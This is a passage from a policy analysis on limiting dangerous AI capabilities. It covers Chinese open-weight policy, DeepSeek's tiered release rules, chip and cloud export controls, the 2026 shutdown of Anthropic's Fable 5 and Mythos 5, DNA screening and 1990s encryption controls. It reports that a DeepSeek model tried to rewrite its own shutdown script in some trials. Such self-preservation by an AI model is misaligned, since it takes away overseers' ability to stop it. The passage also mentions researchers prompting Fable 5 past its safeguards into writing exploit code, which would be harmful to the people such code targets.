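China's government can stop its companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not find the risk of Kimi K3 or its predecessors unacceptable. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he asked for stronger risk awareness and safeguards against loss of control. Webster interprets this as a sign that the leadership has not yet decided how to balance the two.

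In early July, before the October draft, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. According to The Wire China, the options went as far as barring public release. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a proposal for simple licences for weaker models and close monitoring of stronger ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026) goes further in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* and thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

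The licensing exemption for hosted services supports this forecast, because it would let companies keep selling their best models abroad without publishing them. The simplified licence for open-source exports counts against it, but even a simple licence would give officials a chance to stop a release, which they don't routinely have now.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen seem more likely to prompt restrictions. Officials may also think they can safely wait. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the Americans should encounter any new danger first, and Beijing could then block the next release. This works only if the danger becomes apparent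 within those six months. If the first attack comes a year after a closed American model gains the capability, the Chinese equivalent will already have been public for six months.

### Reasons to keep publishing

Chinese developers are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company that cannot serve every customer can publish its weights and let others supply the hardware. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the model directly, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's software.

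Open releases also help with trust and publicity. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, and the company changed its mind after seeing the attention that DeepSeek's R1 received. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Startups also use open releases to attract investors and staff.

Open models help the Chinese government by spreading Chinese technology and perhaps Chinese technical standards. People have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Singapore's national AI programme based its own model on Qwen. A Lawfare commentary compares the weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecom companies once used to enter developing countries. In both cases, customers get the first product almost free and then depend on the technology around it.

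Cheung and Wang also report that an engineer at Z.ai says publishing the largest models adds little security risk because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. This argument is weakened by the fact that people can rent hardware or use smaller models distilled from the large ones, and Z.ai benefits if regulators accept it.

Commercial interest doesn't always favour openness. Alibaba, which sells cloud services and has the hardware to host its own models, offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service earlier in 2026. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing weights for its best models, while asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does. If such fees are hard to collect, keeping models closed will look more attractive. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout.

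### DeepSeek's conditions

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing it (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and it places each model in one of three tiers for each area (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)).

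| Tier | Where the model stands in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with the strongest open-weight model or better, but below the leading models | Comparison with "red lines", strict safeguards and explicit approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading models or better | As L2, with a documented safety margin below the red lines |

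Testers must examine every candidate for open release without the hosted service's filters, because those filters don't come with downloaded weights. In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off.

For L2 models, DeepSeek also says it will prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing in stages (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's teams, including management, safety, legal and product. It may invite outside experts (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

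A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors, which causes two problems. Suppose closed models reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in January and DeepSeek reaches it in July. By then the closed models have improved further, so DeepSeek's model falls into L2. A developer that always stays six months behind would never face the L3 rule, however dangerous its models became, and only the red lines could stop a release. If a rival then publishes something stronger in August, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Tse and colleagues warned about this ratchet, in which each release makes the next one look harmless. DeepSeek partly allows for it by promising to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

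Whether DeepSeek holds back a release therefore depends mostly on the red lines. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, where outsiders can't check it. 程 notes that quantifying the margin is still an open problem. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

Perfect compliance by one company would do little to solve the coordination problem. If one of the five developers in the earlier example always withheld and the other four each still had a 0.9 probability of withholding, the chance that all five withhold would rise only from 59% to 66%. DeepSeek's policy will matter more if other developers copy it or the government makes it compulsory.

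### Other tiered proposals

Özcan and colleagues want risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, to determine how open a model is. Cheung and Wang describe state schemes that several Chinese scholars have proposed. Chen Bing of Nankai University would sort open-source technology by its importance to the country. The researcher Huang Li would have the government list abilities that rule out a model's publication, such as working out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

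| Proposal | What decides a model's tier | Who decides | Strictest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Comparison with other models | The developer | No weights without a documented margin |
| Commerce Ministry discussions, July 2026 | How advanced the model is | Government | No public release |
| Chen Bing | Strategic importance and national security | Government | No open release in principle, or a strictly limited one |
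| Huang Li | Specific dangerous abilities | Government | No weights |

Huang's list addresses misuse most directly, because it doesn't exempt a model merely for being second best. It would be hard to apply to hacking, because Huang would bar the open release of models that could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Almost any good programming model could be used that way, including those that defenders need. Chen's scheme protects China's interests, which only partly overlap with other countries' interests. A government using it could hold back a harmless model for its strategic value and publish one that mainly endangers other countries.

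The state schemes have one large advantage over DeepSeek's: a government can bind every developer in its territory, so a single decision replaces several separate chances of a release. But that decision may be wrong. The Wire China warns that nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model released under a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

### Enforcing a ban

If one government restricts open models and another doesn't, the first has to act against copies published abroad. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports the view that downloadable weights would make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy disagrees, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. MacCarthy compares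 the objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, a claim that has not stopped many countries from banning guns.

MacCarthy is probably right about very large models. Few people own the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for K3, so most users have to rent them, and a cloud provider could refuse to host a prohibited model. But when a small model runs on one gaming card, the authorities can enforce a ban only against the user. Modified models are a further difficulty, and the Atlantic Council asks what a ban on Chinese models would mean for an American startup that has improved one, or for a modified version hosted in Europe. Attackers in countries that didn't adopt an American ban could also still get the weights and use them against American targets.

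## Which chokepoints can be controlled

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Five questions help to identify them:

1. How many people or companies would have to cooperate?
2. How easily can someone get around the control?
3. Does anyone notice a breach?
4. Can anyone reverse it?
5. What does the control cost legitimate users?

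The wood packaging rule from biosecurity does well on the first and last of these questions. A limited number of facilities treat the wood, and the treatment is cheap. The rule does worse on the others, because companies can cheat, inspectors check only a sample of shipments, and an established beetle is very hard to remove. It still seems to have reduced infestation, so a chokepoint can be worth using even if it does poorly on several of these questions.

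### Chips and computing power

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's supply.

Some chips get past the restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

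A leak of chips does less damage than a leak of weights, because each chip adds only a little computing power. At 64 chips per copy, 140,000 chips could run about 2,200 copies of Kimi K3. They would do much less to close the gap in training, where a single leading American company may use hundreds of thousands of chips.

The earlier formula for followers gives a rough estimate of the delay from export controls. If the controls cut a developer's computing power to a third of what it would otherwise have had, the developer's lag grows by log 3 / log *G* years, whatever the developer's size. With *G* = 10, as before, that is 5.7 months. If smuggling raises the developer's computing power to half of what it would otherwise have had, the added lag falls to 3.6 months, so smuggling would undo a little over a third of the delay.

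Chatham House's main objection to chip controls is that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms. DeepSeek built a highly competitive model with careful memory management and synthetic data, despite limits on its chips. This is a good argument against treating chips as a permanent barrier, but delaying developers by some months could still be useful. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. It might have narrowed faster without them, but nobody has a good estimate of how fast.

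American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration loosened controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress considered a bill requiring companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, to create demand for domestic chips. If those chips become good enough, the United States will lose control of this chokepoint.

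Foreign companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that in November the department issued an interim rule to limit remote access from certain countries. However, a ban on renting could push some customers towards smuggled chips, which are harder to monitor and which nobody can switch off. A cloud company, by contrast, knows who its customer is and can end the rental.

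### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told officials about this.

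The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence for any foreigner to access either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

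On June 26 the department let selected trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News (2026)), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming requests.

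The shutdown probably prevented very little misuse. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. By the marginal risk test, the bypass therefore gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Commerce's own testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. In the government's defence, officials may not have known on June 12 whether the technique would unlock anything worse, and a pause on a hosted model is easy to reverse.

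The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. One provision it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export.

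American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an answer from a hosted model counts as such a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract the technology through distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its compiled code, and the rules don't count sharing compiled code as a deemed export.

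Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued over its lost access (Stanciuc 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Commerce withdrew the order a week later without settling whether hosted access is an export. The law also creates a perverse incentive to publish weights, because published software is generally exempt from these rules. A developer that gives its weights to everybody therefore has a better legal defence than one that keeps them and monitors its users.

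Hosted access does well on all five questions except the burden on other users. One company could cut off access within hours and restore it later, but it had to cut off hundreds of millions of people to exclude the few who mattered. A provider that already knew who its customers were could have complied by cutting off fewer people. Identity checks therefore make later restrictions affect fewer other users, although honest customers have to put up with the checks all the time.

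Reddie worries about leaving such decisions to companies, whose commercial interests may differ from the public's. Governments can misuse the power too. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has suggested that export controls can keep AI companies in line, a different purpose from slowing the spread of a capability (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The order may also have sent customers to models that nobody can monitor. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both as responses to the order. The order can have affected only the timing or advertising of GLM-5.2, since Z.ai can't have built the model in a day. Still, Fable 5's disappearance gave customers a good reason to want a model that no government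 could switch off.

### Hosting sites and large machines

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Once a developer has published a model's weights, those companies are the sites that host the files and the cloud providers that rent out machines to run the model.

A hosting site can refuse an upload or remove a model, which mostly slows people who wouldn't know where else to look. Removal also comes late. The larger gpt-oss model was downloaded about 100,000 times a day, so if a site took a week to remove an equally popular model, it would by then have served about 700,000 downloads, many of them repeats. Anyone with a copy can put it on another site, perhaps in another country, or share it directly, as users did with LLaMA.

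Hardware is a better chokepoint for the largest models. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $1.9 million. Renting them for a day at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $4,600. A criminal gang could afford the rental much more easily, so a cloud provider could make it considerably harder for the gang to get the chips by checking customers' identities. Few honest customers need 64 linked chips, so the burden of these checks would be small.

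This chokepoint has two weaknesses. A provider that respects its customers' privacy can see that somebody has rented 64 chips but may not know which model is running on them. The control also stops working for a capability once a model that can run on a gaming card has it.

### DNA synthesis screening

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily, and the consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

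Screening works regardless of where the customer got the instructions, much as heat treatment works on any insect in the wood, so it can still stop an attack after every control on AI has failed. It is also becoming more important as knowledge gets easier to obtain. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that four leading AI companies disclosed in mid-2025 that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts.

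But screening has done badly in tests. In 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI may make orders easier to disguise. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft found that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

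Better reporting would help as much as better software. Suppose every company screens and each fails to catch a dangerous order 10% of the time. A patient buyer who can keep trying new companies will eventually succeed. Now suppose that half of all refusals lead to a report, and that the police stop the buyer after the first one. The chance that the buyer succeeds before then is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

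If every refusal led to a report, it would be 10%.

Screening DNA orders places little burden on legitimate users, since most orders have nothing to do with pathogens. But the legal requirements are weak. An American framework from 2024 applied only to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Some buyers could also bypass the companies by making DNA with laboratory machines, and a state can make its own. Cyberattacks have no equivalent final step that a supplier could refuse to provide. The closest control is for victims to keep their own software patched.

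### Comparing the chokepoints

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Good" means good for whoever is trying to control the chokepoint, so a good rating for cost means a low cost.

| Chokepoint | Few hands | Hard to bypass | Breach noticed | Breach reversible | Low cost to users | Whom it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | States and their AI companies |
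| Hosted access | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Individuals, organised criminals |
| Sites that host weights | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Individuals |
| Rented hardware for large models | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Organised criminals, individuals |
| DNA synthesis screening | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Individuals, small groups |
| Weight security | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Organised criminals |
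| Distillation defences | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Rival AI companies |
| Data filtering | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Individuals, small groups |
| Release decisions | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Individuals, organised criminals |

Weight security is rated fair for bypass because it seems to stop most criminals but not the best intelligence agencies, whose thefts may stay hidden for years. Distillation defences make copying harder, but a rival can get around them by using many accounts and resellers. Data filtering is rated fair for biology, where restoring the missing knowledge takes extra data and skill, but it would be rated poor for hacking. Release decisions are easy for outsiders to see, but any developer can undo everyone else's restraint.

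The rating for hosted access applies to ordinary operation, with monitoring and account bans. A worldwide shutdown like the one in June would rate poor on cost. Smuggled chips eventually wear out or become obsolete, so a breach of chip controls is less permanent than a leak of model weights, though nobody can undo it in the meantime.

Only hosted access and rented hardware rate well for reversal, because the provider keeps what the user needs and can stop supplying it. The other chokepoints try to prevent something from changing hands, and once that happens, the controller has no further influence over it. Adding up the ratings in each row would therefore be a mistake. If a single breach could lead to a catastrophe, a poor rating for reversal may matter more than good ratings for everything else.

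States can get around most of these controls, apart from those on chips. Nearly all of them slow an individual with little money, until someone publishes a small model that has the capability. Organised criminals fall in between, since they can pay for hardware and fake identities but probably can't train a leading model.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to stop the spread of software before. During the Cold War it classed strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key, as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if they limited its keys to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape's web browser had this limit in its foreign version, while the American version used 128 bits.

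A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which soon proved too few. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. In 1993 the US government had also tried the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave officials a way to obtain the keys, and hardly anyone bought it.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann until January 1996, then dropped the case without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters published the source code of a new version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote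 their own programs. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

The parallel holds best for published weights. Copies are free, foreign developers offer substitutes, and one person can defeat the control for everyone. The legal problem is also similar. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

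The parallel with encryption is weaker for unpublished models. A good programmer could write an encryption program from public mathematics, and any home computer could run it. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of chips, and running one may take dozens. Governments could use chip factories and cloud providers to slow AI today, but they had no equivalent for encryption in the 1990s.

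The encryption controls also weakened security long after they ended. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use it. A restriction on AI models could similarly leave foreign hospitals and software maintainers with weaker defensive tools.

Finally, the controls did delay some people. Ordinary users abroad went without strong encryption in their browsers for years, while anyone determined to have it could download PGP. Officials had wanted nearly the opposite, because they were worried about foreign governments and criminals. For a dangerous AI capability, much of the purpose of a control is to delay people who would use only what is easy to get, so one that leaked as badly as the encryption rules could still prevent some attacks.
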